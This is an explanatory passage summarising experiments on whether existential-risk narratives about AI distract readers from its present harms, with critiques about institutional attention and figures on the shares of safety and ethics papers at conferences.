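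In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do it, and how much it would matter.

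People who read the warnings thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

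The one exception was in the second experiment, where readers of the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small, statistically insignificant rise instead. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people worry less about other things.

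They are much weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A minister who worries about both kinds of harm may be able to introduce a bill on only one of them this year.

*Whose Safety?* counts papers at academic conferences, which gives a rough test of whether safety research displaced ethics research there. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. The ethics share stayed at roughly 5% to 7% throughout, and because the conferences were growing, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics research might have grown faster without a rival for students and grants, and these figures don't measure how donors or legislators divided their attention.
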